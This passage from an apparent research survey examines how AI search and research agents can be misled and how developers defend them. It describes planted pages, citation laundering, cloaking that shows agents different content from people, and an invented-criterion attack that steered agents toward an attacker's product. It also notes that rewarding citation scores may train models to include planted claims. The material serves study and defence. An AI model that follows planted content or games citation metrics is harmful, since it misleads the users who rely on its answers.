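Another approach is to look for a short passage that is enough on its own to reproduce the answer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents a system called BLIP that does this. One use is a database of police records, where journalists want to extract the names of officers who used force from more than 3,500 cases totaling about 1.5 million pages. A model may extract a name from a 35-page file, but without a pointer to the right passage, someone has to read the file to check it.

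BLIP first divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by how relevant they seem to the question and the answer. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on, until the model reproduces the original answer. If this takes too many blocks, it switches to a faster search that repeatedly halves the range. BLIP then deletes sentences from the remaining text, restoring any whose removal changes the answer. When no more sentences can be deleted, it shows the user what is left.

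Lin and colleagues tested the system on five collections of 500 questions each, covering scientific papers, Wikipedia, contracts and medical texts. The final passage made up 3–11% of the original text. Finding it took 4–10 seconds and cost 1.1–1.4 times as much as answering the question, which more than doubled the total cost. On one collection, deleting sentences one by one from the full text would have taken more than two hours per question and cost over 100 times as much as the answer.

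Three models were also asked to list the sentences behind their own answers. When a model received only those sentences, it gave the original answer in 37–79% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. BLIP's passages passed this test in 100% of cases, but only because BLIP never stops at a passage that fails it. That doesn't mean the answers were right or that the passages would convince a person.

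A more demanding test used questions about tables for which the researchers knew exactly which rows contained the answer. BLIP found exactly those rows for 96–100% of questions, while the models' own lists matched them for 58–83%. A model can therefore list the wrong sources for its own answer, even when the answer is correct.

A passage can lead a model to give an answer without supporting that answer. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a user asks when a scientific paper came out. The paper's reference list mentions another paper from the same year, and that line alone is enough for the model to give the right year. In another example, the user asks for the average of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the system might return only the 3 as its passage, which matches the average but doesn't establish it. BLIP can search for several different passages so that the user can reject bad ones,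 with only a modest increase in overhead.

Removing a passage tests whether the answer depended on it, while BLIP tests whether the passage would have been enough. In the Berlin example, a model might give the right answer with no text at all, so BLIP could shrink the passage to nothing. That would be a useful warning that the answer came from the model's memory rather than from any source cited beside it.

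Neither method is much help to someone using a commercial search assistant, because both need the exact text that the model received. They also examine only a single step from text to answer, whereas a deep-research agent decides what to search for next based on what it has already read, as Luo and colleagues emphasise. If a planted page led the agent to compare only the attacker's products, removing the page just before the agent writes its report would not reveal the page's effect on the earlier searches.

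A list of an agent's searches doesn't show which source supports each claim, or how. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that records of what an agent did often have this problem. It calls for linking every key claim to specific evidence and leaving contradictions between sources visible. This would make an agent's reports much easier to check, provided the agent recorded the links while working rather than reconstructing them afterwards.

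### Who wrote the cited page?

A cited page can exist, support the claim and shape the answer even if nobody has checked what it says. One reason is that AI wrote some of the pages that AI assistants cite. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their public websites. The answers cited 26,266 different web addresses. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of these and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

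Pangram classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. The share was 7.3% for ChatGPT's sources, 9.4% for Perplexity's, 14.7% for Gemini's, and 27.8% for Copilot's.

These figures depend on how well the detector works. It made no mistakes on 200 texts written by people and 200 that the researchers had generated with recent models. On 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, it missed 31%. If it also missed 31% of the AI-generated pages among those cited, and never flagged a page written by a person, the true share would be 16% / 0.69, or about 23%. But people may have written some of the 105 articles, in which case the detector missed fewer than it seems.

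An AI-generated page can still be accurate. Some of the flagged pages were on the US National Institutes of Health's website, which hosts scientific papers, and a researcher may have used AI only to polish the English. But 28 of the flagged pages came from factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and states on its homepage that "Accuracy is hard." An assistant that cites such a page presents another AI system's answer as a source.

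AI-generated pages also make it easier to pass off one source as several, as in the false-consensus attack described earlier, because anyone can have a model rewrite an article in five styles within minutes.

A site's reputation rarely helps readers judge a citation. Of the pages that Pangram flagged, 97% were outside the 25 most-cited websites. Across the whole audit, 59% of the websites that the assistants cited appeared only once. Most readers will never have heard of these sites.

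### Citation laundering

A citation can pass all these checks and still support a false claim if the cited content was planted. The last sentence of the filter-jug answer, for example, falsely claims that the ClearJug removes more lead than any other jug. Page E exists and contains exactly this claim. The recommendation would disappear if the developers removed page E from the model's input, so the citation is also faithful. If they ran BLIP, it would probably return the manufacturer's own sentence from page E.

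The false sentence improves the answer's citation scores. Without it, two of four sentences would be fully supported and three of five citations would count, for a recall of 50% and a precision of 60%. With it, recall is 60% and precision is 67%. A company that rewards its model for high citation scores may therefore be training it to include well-cited planted claims. Luo and colleagues list this as a known weakness of citation checking, because a citation to a poisoned source passes as long as the source supports the claim.

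A faithful model, one that bases its answers strictly on the pages it reads, will cite more accurately, but planted pages can also change its answers more easily. A model that relies on memory has some protection against new planted pages, as GPT-5.4-mini's results suggested earlier, but citations it adds afterwards don't explain its answers. Developers want a model that relies on good pages and ignores bad ones, and a faithfulness test doesn't measure whether a model can tell them apart.

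Citation laundering occurs when a planted claim gains credibility because an otherwise sound answer cites it. On a forum, a reader might see that a recommendation came from an account with no history and that two other users disagreed. In the answer, the assistant states the recommendation confidently, with a link, among other statements that are well supported. Zhang and colleagues' study of edited Reddit discussions, described earlier, found recommendations for a nonexistent restaurant that had been laundered this way.

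Spot checks don't help much. Suppose a report has 40 citations and a reader opens three at random. If eight of the 40 fail to support their sentences because the model was careless, the reader has about a 50% chance of finding at least one. If the model was careful but one citation leads to a planted page, the reader has a 3 in 40 chance, or 7.5%, of opening that page. Even then, the page will agree with the report. More likely, the reader sees three good sources and becomes more confident in all 40 claims, including the planted one.

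A better question is who could have put the claim on the page. Luo and colleagues describe a study by Mochizuki and colleagues that rates cited websites by how easily an outsider could add content to them. On political topics in Japan and the United States, assistants often cited sites where this was easy. Such a rating would be more useful to a reader than the site's fame, because a well-known site may let anyone post. It wouldn't help with a company's own website, where outsiders can't post but the owner has an obvious interest in what appears there.

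Laundering can also happen more than once. Luo and colleagues warn that people may publish AI-written reports on the web, where other agents find and cite them. A second report could cite the first one for the claim about the ClearJug without mentioning page E. A reader who follows the link would find a long report with dozens of references and have to trace the claim back another step to discover that it came from the manufacturer.

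### Cloaking

All of this assumes that the reader and the application see the same page. A website can send different versions to different visitors, which is called cloaking. Spammers have long used it to send one page to a search engine's automated visitor and another to people. Luo and colleagues explain that cloaking could also work on research agents, because a website can recognise requests from the software that fetches an agent's pages. The agent would receive the planted text, while a person who followed the citation would see a clean page.

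Nobody knows how often this happens. Luo and colleagues analysed 34 studies of attacks on research agents and defences against them, and none specifically examined cloaking. Luo and colleagues base their account of cloaking on older work about search engines and on reasoning about how agents fetch pages.

Cloaking can backfire on the attacker if the clean page doesn't mention the claim, because a reader who opens it will notice that it doesn't support the answer. A cleverer attacker would keep the claim on both versions and show only the agent extra evidence, such as an invented laboratory test. The reader would find the claim that the ClearJug is good at removing lead, which matches the answer, but would never see the fake test that persuaded the model. The clean version would also look harmless to journalists, moderators and anyone else investigating the site.

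The possibility of cloaking also makes a failed citation harder to interpret. When a page doesn't support a claim in the answer, the model may have misread it, the owner may have edited it since, or the site may have sent the model something else. Luo and colleagues note that when a link doesn't open, a reader similarly can't tell whether the model invented the page, the owner deleted it, or the site showed it only to the agent. An archived copy can show that a page once existed, but the site can send the archive's software a different version from the one it sent the model. Finding out what the model read requires a copy of the text that the application received at the time.

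## Do readers notice when an answer misleads them?

A reader can catch a misleading answer by recognising an error or by checking a source. In experiments, people recognise errors fairly well on subjects they know but poorly on others, and they rarely check sources. In the five experiments described here, researchers tested bad citations, wrong answers, and a chatbot they had altered themselves. None of the experiments tested answers containing text that an outsider had planted in a web page or an email, so we have to infer how well readers notice such claims.

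### Few people open the sources

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025). When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

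The summary probably doesn't account for all of that drop. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 queries through Google in late 2024 and got an AI summary for 49% of the questions but only 4% of the searches for a particular website. People looking for a particular website nearly always click. The 1% figure doesn't depend on this comparison, though habits may have changed since March 2025.

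A citation exposes an error only if the reader opens the page and the page reveals the error. If the reader opens it with probability *q*, and an opened page reveals the error with probability *d*, the chance is

*q* × *d*

If *q* is Pew's 1% and *d* is an invented 50%, the citation exposes 1 error in 200. In the earlier medicine example, *d* was only 1 in 100 because whoever planted the wrong dose also wrote the cited page, so the chance that the citation exposes the error is 1 in 10,000. People may open sources more often when they ask about a medicine than about a film, so *q* could be higher for serious questions.

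Readers seldom check citations, even when it takes only a second. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each typed ten questions of their own into a website and rated how much they trusted ChatGPT's answers. About two thirds of them saw one or five numbered citations beside each answer. They could see a cited page's address by moving the mouse over its number, but they did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and more than half never did it. No type of question prompted significantly more checking.

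The effort of checking can't be the whole explanation, because this check took almost none. It also revealed very little, so some participants may have reasoned that an address alone wouldn't tell them whether the answer was right.

### Citations reassure people who don't read them

In the same experiment, average trust was 7.73 out of 10 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. Some participants saw random citations taken from other people's questions, so an answer about the moon could cite a page about car insurance.

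Ding and colleagues report in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their results support this only weakly. In their statistical model, citations add 0.394 points and randomness subtracts 0.268, a net gain of 0.126. The only direct comparison is between answers with random citations that participants had checked, which scored 7.55, and answers with no citations, which scored 7.73. The difference was not significant. The analysis also treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each participant gave about ten, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

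Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that people check when they already have doubts, but what participants found may also have lowered their trust. People who checked a random citation still rated the next few answers about as highly as they had before checking.

Li and Aral ran a much larger test with 4,927 US adults in spring 2024. Everyone saw the same nine Google AI answers, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, but the presentation varied by group. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and Li and Aral averaged the ratings into a trust score.

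| Change in presentation | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| References added | +0.09 |
| One reference replaced with a broken or irrelevant link | −0.02 (no detectable effect) |
| Colours marking how certain statements are | −0.16 |
| Only the doubtful statements marked, instead of both kinds | −0.34 |
| An explanation of how AI search works, with its limitations | −0.01 (no detectable effect) |

The gain from references is real but small, at 1.5% of the length of the scale. The result for bad links is more important. Its margin of error runs from about −0.05 to +0.01, so participants penalised bad links very slightly, if at all.

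Readers may not have checked the links. Li and Aral counted clicks anywhere on the page, so they can't tell who opened a link, though people spent about six seconds longer on answers with references. They spent the most time on their first answer, but those who got a bad link in it trusted it no less. The coloured marks, which readers could see without clicking, had a larger effect than the bad links.

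Both studies varied the citations but not the text of the answers. Someone who trusts a correct answer because of an irrelevant link has a bad reason for trusting it but hasn't been misled. Two of Google's nine answers did contain errors in the text. The one on fighting inflation recommended tax cuts and more public spending, which are remedies for *falling* prices, and cited an article about falling prices. Participants still trusted it more than the answer on gun control, which scored lowest, though strong opinions about guns may explain the low score.

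### Clues that disappear

A page of search results names several websites and sometimes shows that they disagree. A single AI answer can hide these clues. Readers probably miss more errors without them, but none of the five experiments tests this directly.

Li and Aral come closest. They showed one group the AI-written text as if it were an ordinary Google result and told them that no AI had produced it. Trust rose by 0.04, and the difference disappeared in a stricter statistical test. So believing that a machine had written the answer made little difference to how much people trusted it. But the "ordinary result" was a featured snippet, a box in which Google displays a single extract as the answer. It had no competing results beside it, so both groups lacked the clues a full results page would have given.

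### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested whether a convincing explanation can make a wrong answer believable. They showed each of 205 people 40 exam questions with an AI's answers and explanations. Ten answers were right and had sound explanations. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written explanations to make them convincing. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on.

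The abstract reports "nearly identical" trust in both kinds of explanation, but that is true only of some ratings. In about 65% of cases, participants said they had judged by the explanation, and their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all cases, participants trusted wrong answers about 0.37 points less than right ones. Participants chose these reasons themselves, so the first comparison doesn't prove that the explanations kept them from noticing the errors.

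The difference between subjects was much larger:

| Subject | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 |

In medicine and business, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that explanations in these fields can seem authoritative because they cite facts and figures, while a reader can follow a mathematical argument and notice where it fails. People also trusted wrong answers more on hard questions, scoring them 0.20 points higher than right ones. On easy questions, they scored wrong answers 3.69 and right ones 4.98.

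Explanations with citations or statistics were the most persuasive in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone worked better than flattery or sympathy. A planted page can have both features if it cites an invented study in a neutral tone. Fan and colleagues discarded the explanations that another model rated least trustworthy, so their results describe well-made falsehoods rather than typical AI mistakes. This makes the results more relevant to planted text, because an attacker can also discard the versions that don't work.

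Age and education made some difference. Participants aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than right ones, while those over 65 trusted them 1.07 points less. Few participants were over 65, so that figure is uncertain, but older participants were also more likely to say they had relied on their own knowledge.

### Following advice they doubt

Noticing a problem doesn't always protect people. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) observed 15 people who didn't work in computer security as they set up a Windows computer with help from a security chatbot. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version they had retrained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters, turning off the screen lock, or running two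 antivirus programs at once.

Lit and colleagues report that eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. That would mean people followed bad advice in at least 20 of the 30 tasks, but the reported total is only 16, which is still more than half. This figure probably overstates how often people would follow bad advice at home, because the written instructions told participants to act on the chatbot's advice and participants had no internet access to check it.

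Many participants sensed that something was wrong. In the tasks where Lit and colleagues could classify people's trust, participants trusted the sound version 34 times out of 42 and the altered version 11 times out of 28. But several followed advice they distrusted because they had no better idea of what to do and no other source of expert help. One, who had never configured a firewall, carried out the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness".

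Participants were more likely to notice misleading advice when they could picture the danger. Five of the six people advised to turn off the screen lock distrusted the chatbot, since it is easy to imagine a stranger reading an unlocked screen. Four of the six advised to run a second antivirus program trusted the advice because a second program sounds like extra protection, but two running together can interfere with each other.

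Accurate directions also made bad advice more acceptable. Some people trusted the chatbot more when it correctly told them which menu to open, although the directions had no bearing on whether the setting was safe. One participant's trust rose from 2 to 3 out of 5 after the chatbot told them to disable the screen lock, apparently because it had shown them the right panel. Accurate information could make readers more likely to believe a planted claim in the same answer. For example, a reader who knows that the first two restaurants in a list are good has some reason to trust the third recommendation.

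### When an outsider wrote the claim

These experiments resemble planted content to different degrees. Lit and colleagues imitated an attacker who has tampered with the model itself, which takes far more access than editing a web page. Fan and colleagues imitated someone who controls the explanations. The two citation studies had no attacker, only links that didn't support the text.

Planted claims could be harder to notice than the errors in these studies. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, three quarters of the answers were wrong, whereas a planted claim may be the only false sentence in a long report. A reader who suspects that a citation is random can confirm this by checking it, but a planted page will support the answer. An attacker can also choose a subject that few readers know well, and all these results suggest that people do worst on such subjects.

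However, planted claims often promote something, and readers may be more suspicious of a recommendation than of an exam answer. The antivirus advert described earlier, which came at the end of a summary about a rugby injury, would puzzle most people. Readers might also look up a product they had never heard of.

An experiment could settle this by giving people answers with working links, based on either a clean page or one with a planted claim, and recording what they choose. If the claim raised the share of people picking a product from 10% to 15%, detecting that difference reliably would take about 680 people in each group. This is feasible, since Li and Aral recruited seven times that number for their whole study.

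### Will readers learn caution?

The problem might shrink as people gain experience. Many have learned to ignore adverts and to distrust emails that promise them large sums of money, and they could learn to distrust AI answers too.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly such learning happens. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for, and the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some students, right half the time for others, and always wrong for the rest. In the fifth, it always disagreed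 with the student on a question the student had been unsure about.

The students did learn from the assistant's earlier mistakes. In the fifth conversation, 95% adopted its answer when it had always been right, 80% when it had been right half the time, and 61% when it had always been wrong. Even 61% is high for an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row, though about 40% would have been expected to switch by chance because the students were so unsure of their original answers.

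Over the first four conversations, the consistently wrong assistant's success in changing students' minds fell from 56% to 35% on questions where they had felt confident. So the students had become more careful, but much of that care disappeared on a question they weren't sure about, which is the kind people usually bring to an assistant.

The last conversation also raised students' average confidence from 21% to 76% without making them more accurate, as the share of correct answers went from 51% to 47%. The assistant argued for a false answer about half the time, so accuracy had little room to improve. But false answers persuaded students about as often as true ones (82% and 76%), and the difference could be due to chance.

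People learned whether to trust an assistant only when they were told the correct answers. Jones and colleagues found that, without this feedback, people adopted the answer of a consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time and that of a consistently right one 38% of the time. The researchers conclude that the two were equally persuasive, so the gap doesn't mean that people prefer bad advice. But after four conversations with an assistant that was always wrong, people had not learned to distrust its answer in the fifth.

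Tone isn't a reliable warning either. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success in these conversations, but it made the written explanations in Fan and colleagues' study less persuasive. A reader who learned to distrust flattery could still be misled by the neutral style, which worked best in that study.

Other results suggest that people learn little from exposure to wrong answers alone. Fan and colleagues' participants saw mostly wrong answers, yet their average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions. The paper reports that trust dropped to about 2 after people had "detected" ten wrong answers in a row, but it counts any rating from 1 to 3 as a detection, so these people were already giving low ratings and another was to be expected.

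Li and Aral found that frequent users of AI search trusted its answers more than other people did, and that references affected both groups about equally. People who trust a tool will use it more, so this doesn't prove that use makes people less careful. But the frequent users showed no sign of the caution they should have learned from experience.

How fast people could learn in daily life depends on how often they discover an error. If someone reads *n* answers a year, a share *p* of them misleading, and later finds out about a share *r* of those, the number of lessons per year is

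*n* × *p* × *r*

With invented values of 1,000 answers, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, that makes one lesson a year, while Jones and colleagues' students had four in a single sitting. The lesson may also be unclear. Those students judged fairly well how often the assistant had been wrong, but not why. They thought it was about as likely to have made honest errors as to have been instructed to mislead them. A person who mistakes a planted claim for an ordinary error may check a second website next time without considering that the same author could have written both.

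The share *r* also varies with the subject. The family that looks for a nonexistent restaurant will discover the error the same evening. The man who called the false cruise line number found out the next day, when he saw the charges on his card. Someone who buys a useless supplement may feel better anyway, or blame the dose, and keep trusting the assistant that recommended it.

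## What can an application's design guarantee?

Since readers catch few misleading answers, much of the protection has to come from the application. Most defences only make an error less likely. For example, a developer can train a model to resist planted commands but can't prove that it will resist the next one. A guarantee, by contrast, holds whatever an attacker writes, as long as certain assumptions are true. Guarantees usually come from ordinary program code, because persuasive wording has no effect on it. In the three designs described here, code copies quotations, tracks where data came from, or counts answers drawn from separate sources.

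### Quotations that the model can't alter

When a model quotes a page, it writes the words out again and may change them. A leaflet's "do not take with alcohol" could lose its "not". The application can prevent this by letting the model choose a passage without writing it:

1. Code splits each fetched page into passages, numbers them and stores the text.
2. The model reads the numbered passages and writes its answer. Where it wants a quotation, it writes only a number.
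3. Code replaces the number with the stored passage, in a style that the model's own text can't have.

Developers sometimes call this deterministic quoting. It guarantees that every quotation in the protected style matches the text the application received, character for character. If the model makes up a passage number, the code finds no passage and displays nothing. The guarantee assumes that the code is correct and that readers know the protected style. Readers who don't know it could mistake a sentence the model invented and put in ordinary quotation marks for one the code copied.

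FIDES, a Microsoft system for controlling AI agents, uses a similar technique (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). In one example, a user asks the agent to forward the three latest emails as a chat message. The model writes the name of a variable, a labelled slot in the program's memory, and code replaces that name with the stored emails, so the model doesn't retype them.

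The model can still mislead users by choosing the wrong passages to quote. Suppose a hotel's website promises a full refund to guests who cancel a week ahead, and the next sentence excludes discounted rooms. Quoting only the first sentence would be accurate but misleading. Dividing the page into longer passages leaves the model fewer ways to do this. A page with *n* passages has *n*(*n* + 1) / 2 possible runs of consecutive passages, so the model can choose among 820 excerpts if the passages are 40 sentences, but only 36 if they are eight paragraphs. If the model may also skip sentences and join the rest with ellipses, it has about a trillion options. Quoting whole paragraphs without gaps is therefore safer, though it gives users more to read.

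Copying quotations by code also helps against cloaking. The quotation comes from the application's copy of the page, so the reader sees the text the model received, including any white-on-white text that the model quotes. But the model may not quote the passage that most influenced its answer, and copying by code guarantees nothing about the sentences the model writes around the quotation.

Code copies false statements as exactly as true ones, so the manufacturer's claim that the ClearJug removes more lead than any other jug would appear word for word, in a style that readers associate with accuracy.

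### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is an older method from computer security. Code attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the labels before the data can affect anything important. *SPA* (2026) describes two kinds of label. Confidentiality labels keep secrets from people who shouldn't see them, and integrity labels keep unreliable data from influencing actions that need reliable data.

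In its simplest form, FIDES has two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted. Anything made from several pieces of data gets the lowest trust level among them. If trusted counts as 1 and untrusted as 0, the rule is

trust(result) = min( trust(input₁), …, trust(inputₙ) )

A summary of twenty emails from colleagues and one from a stranger is therefore untrusted. The rule has to be this strict because code can't determine which emails influenced the model's wording.

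Suppose a user asks an agent to email Priya a summary of this week's messages about an office move.

| Data | Made from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's own words | Trusted |
| Decision to send an email | Request | Trusted |
| Priya's address | Request and staff directory | Trusted |
| Messages | Text from anyone who writes to the user | Untrusted |
| Summary | Request and messages | Untrusted |

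The developer sets a policy that the decision to send an email and the recipient's address must be trusted, but the body may be untrusted. This email meets the policy, so code sends it. A stranger's message might contain a command to send the summary to another address. That address is untrusted because it came from the message, so code does not use it, even if a model follows the command.

For this to work, the model that plans the actions must not read the messages, because everything it wrote afterwards would be untrusted too. FIDES keeps the messages in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the messages and writes the summary into another variable. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier design that also kept the text of a malicious email out of the planning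 stage.

CaMeL, a related system, has the model write its plan as a small program in a restricted form of Python. A layer of code then checks each action based on where its data came from. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), this works even when a developer has no access to the model's internals. But Python lets a program change its behaviour while it runs, which makes it difficult to give strong guarantees about how data flows. A stricter language would help.

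### Safe actions, unsafe summaries

The labels ensure that the email goes to Priya, but not that the summary is accurate. Costa and colleagues note that one of the messages could contain a command to leave the summary empty, which the second model might follow. For such cases, they suggest a stricter policy that also requires the body of the email to be trusted. That would block the manipulated summary, along with every accurate summary of untrusted messages.

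A reply to the user gets even less protection than an email. FIDES checks its policies before the agent uses a tool, but Costa and colleagues treat a reply as having no consequences that need a check. If an assistant reads ten web pages and recommends a restaurant, FIDES would check the searches but not the recommendation, which is what an attacker would want to change.

The application could at least show the reader the answer's label. The label "untrusted" isn't very informative, because every answer from the open web would have it. Costa and colleagues also describe a more informative label, the set of people who could have written the data. If Ana and Ben could have written one document, and Ben and Carla another, a summary of both has the label {Ana, Ben, Carla}. The reader can then see whose writing the summary may draw on, though not who influenced which sentence.

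Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted commands. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attacks. With FIDES and its policies, none succeeded. These totals exclude some cases that AgentDojo counts as successful attacks, including those that changed only the text without redirecting the agent or leaking secrets. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of control over actions, but someone who relies on the text would want them counted.

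The protection also made the agent less useful. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, with no attack under way, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without a policy and 42% with one. FIDES completed 50% under the same kind of policy. The paper lists this gain of 8 percentage points among its main findings, but FIDES's completion rate was still 34 points below that of the unprotected agent a company might otherwise use. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, handled the variables better and raised the share of completed travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Part of the loss is unavoidable because some tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file that outsiders could have written.

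FIDES can recover some of these tasks by restricting what the second model passes to the planner. If the planner needs to know only whether an email contains a meeting request, FIDES can limit the second model to answering yes or no, which is one bit of information and too little to contain a command. A choice among *m* options contains log₂ *m* bits, so a choice among eight gives an attacker at most three bits. This restriction protects well against password theft, but it does little for someone who asks whether a supplement is safe, because an attacker can mislead them with a single false "yes".

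All of this depends on the labels being right. In the test, Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A developer facing unknown attackers can't label fields that way. A company might, for example, label its staff directory trusted and forget that a contractor can edit it.

Even with correct labels, the agent can make mistakes of its own. One task was to change the user's password if there was a suspicious payment. The agent saw the amounts and dates but never opened the payment descriptions, which were untrusted. It decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password. The policies allowed this because nothing untrusted had influenced the decision.

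### A vote among sources

Labels show that outsiders could have influenced an answer, but they don't limit that influence. An application can limit it by asking the model the same question several times, each time with a different source, and taking the most common answer. No source can then affect how the model reads the others.

Suppose *a* sources support the leading answer and *b* support the runner-up. An attacker who replaces one source can turn a vote for the leader into a vote for the runner-up, which reduces the margin by 2. After the attacker has replaced *k* sources, the margin is at least

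(*a* − *k*) − (*b* + *k*) = *a* − *b* − 2*k*

If the leading answer has *a* votes, the runner-up has *b*, and an attacker can replace *k* sources, the leader is certain to win when *a* − *b* > 2*k*. An 8 to 2 lead survives two replaced sources, which can reduce it to 6 to 4, but three can produce a 5 to 5 tie. If the attacker could only add sources, each would reduce the margin by one vote instead of two. But an application that always reads ten search results drops an honest page for each planted one that gets in, so each planted page can reduce the margin by two.

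Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built a system called RobustRAG on this principle. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from fetched text. Because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest", one version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer and counts each keyword once per answer. The model then writes the final answer from only the most frequent keywords, without seeing the pages again. A page that names Mount Fuji a hundred times adds at most one to the count for "Fuji". Another version combines the separate runs token by token, adding up the probabilities they give each possible next token. Each probability is between 0 and 1, so one bad source can shift a token's total by at most 1.

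An ordinary security test covers only the attacks that someone thought of trying. Xiang and colleagues instead calculate a lower limit τ on the quality of the answer, such that

*M*(*r*′, *a*) ≥ τ

for every answer *r*′ that an attacker could cause by planting a given number of passages. Here *a* is the correct answer and *M* measures how good *r*′ is. For a factual question, *M* can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so τ = 1 means that no planted text within the limit can make the answer wrong.

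On one set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and it provably answers 38% correctly under any attack within the limit. Its other correct answers might also survive an attack, but this isn't proven. The usual method, in which the model reads all the passages together, answered 69% correctly without an attack but has no such guarantee. In practical tests, RobustRAG cut the success rate of known attacks from over 90% to about 10%. The tested models are now old, and most of the tests used small attacks, such as one planted passage among ten.

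The guarantee holds only if the honest sources that answer the question outnumber the planted ones. A majority of honest sources isn't enough, because if seven of ten pages are honest but only two of those address the question, the three planted pages outnumber them. Bi and colleagues recount that in March 2026 the makers of a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake reviews of it, and several chatbots then recommended it. Every page that said whether the Apollo-9 was any good would be planted, so the guarantee would not hold.

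The winning margin can also be too small. If ten honest reviewers split their votes among several restaurants, and the top two get three votes and two votes, replacing one review can reverse their order. Voting therefore protects answers about settled facts much better than it protects recommendations.

Answering some questions requires combining several pages, such as which of two hotels is nearer the station when each hotel has its own website. RobustRAG can put neighbouring passages into groups and answer from each group, but ten passages in pairs produce only five votes, and one planted passage can corrupt its group. Luo and colleagues add that the guarantee covers a single search. When a research agent runs several searches, an attacker who influences the later ones can affect which pages contribute votes.

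### A false criterion

Luo and colleagues' experiment with a made-up measure, mentioned earlier, shows how much this matters. They invented five competing products in each of 20 categories and wrote reviews, news articles and forum discussions about them. In each category, one product was clearly the best, and the attacker wanted the third-best to win. In 3,520 simulated runs, agents searched these pages in up to three rounds and wrote a report with a top pick. The attacker could publish three pages but didn't know what the agents would search for.

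In one run about portable power stations, the best product was Wattix Grid and the attacker's was Ampere Flow. The attacker's first page was a buying guide that agreed with the honest reviews and didn't mention Ampere Flow, but claimed that most reviewers overlook the "Transient Load Stability Index", a measure that doesn't exist. The second page was a laboratory report that gave Ampere Flow an excellent score on this index, and the third explained the index. The agent read the guide, searched for the index, found the laboratory report and ranked Ampere Flow first, though Ampere Flow led on none of the four ordinary criteria.

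This table gives the share of reports that put the attacker's product first, with 100 runs behind each figure:

| Attack | 18 honest pages per category | 6 honest pages per category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Pages praising the product | 0% | 6% |
| The same pages with a command to the model | 5% | 1% |
| Invented criterion | 16% | 28% |

The agents read the praise in every run and cited it in nearly all of them, but their answers agreed with the honest reviews that contradicted it. No honest page mentioned the invented index, so none contradicted it. When an attacker makes up a term, all the available pages about it are planted.

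The three models differed in how they used the index. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned it in every report but ranked the attacker's product first in only 2.5–7.5% of them. Qwen3.8-Flash ranked that product first in 22.5–47.5% of its reports. An agent can therefore mention a doubtful criterion without letting it decide the result.

Luo and colleagues then tried four defences on these two models. The last column shows whether each defence harmed the reports when there was no attack.

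| Defence | Attacker's product first, under attack | Best product first, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% |
| Discarding pages that contain commands | 20.0% | 100% |
| Dropping searches that stray from the question | 20.0% | 100% |
| Prompt to verify claims | 8.8% | 86.2% |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 100% |

The first defence detected no commands because there were none. The second dropped only 39% of the searches for the invented index, since a question about the stability of power stations is close to the user's question. The verification prompt helped more, but partly because the agents sometimes gave no answer. Even without an attack, 12.5% of the reports named no top pick.

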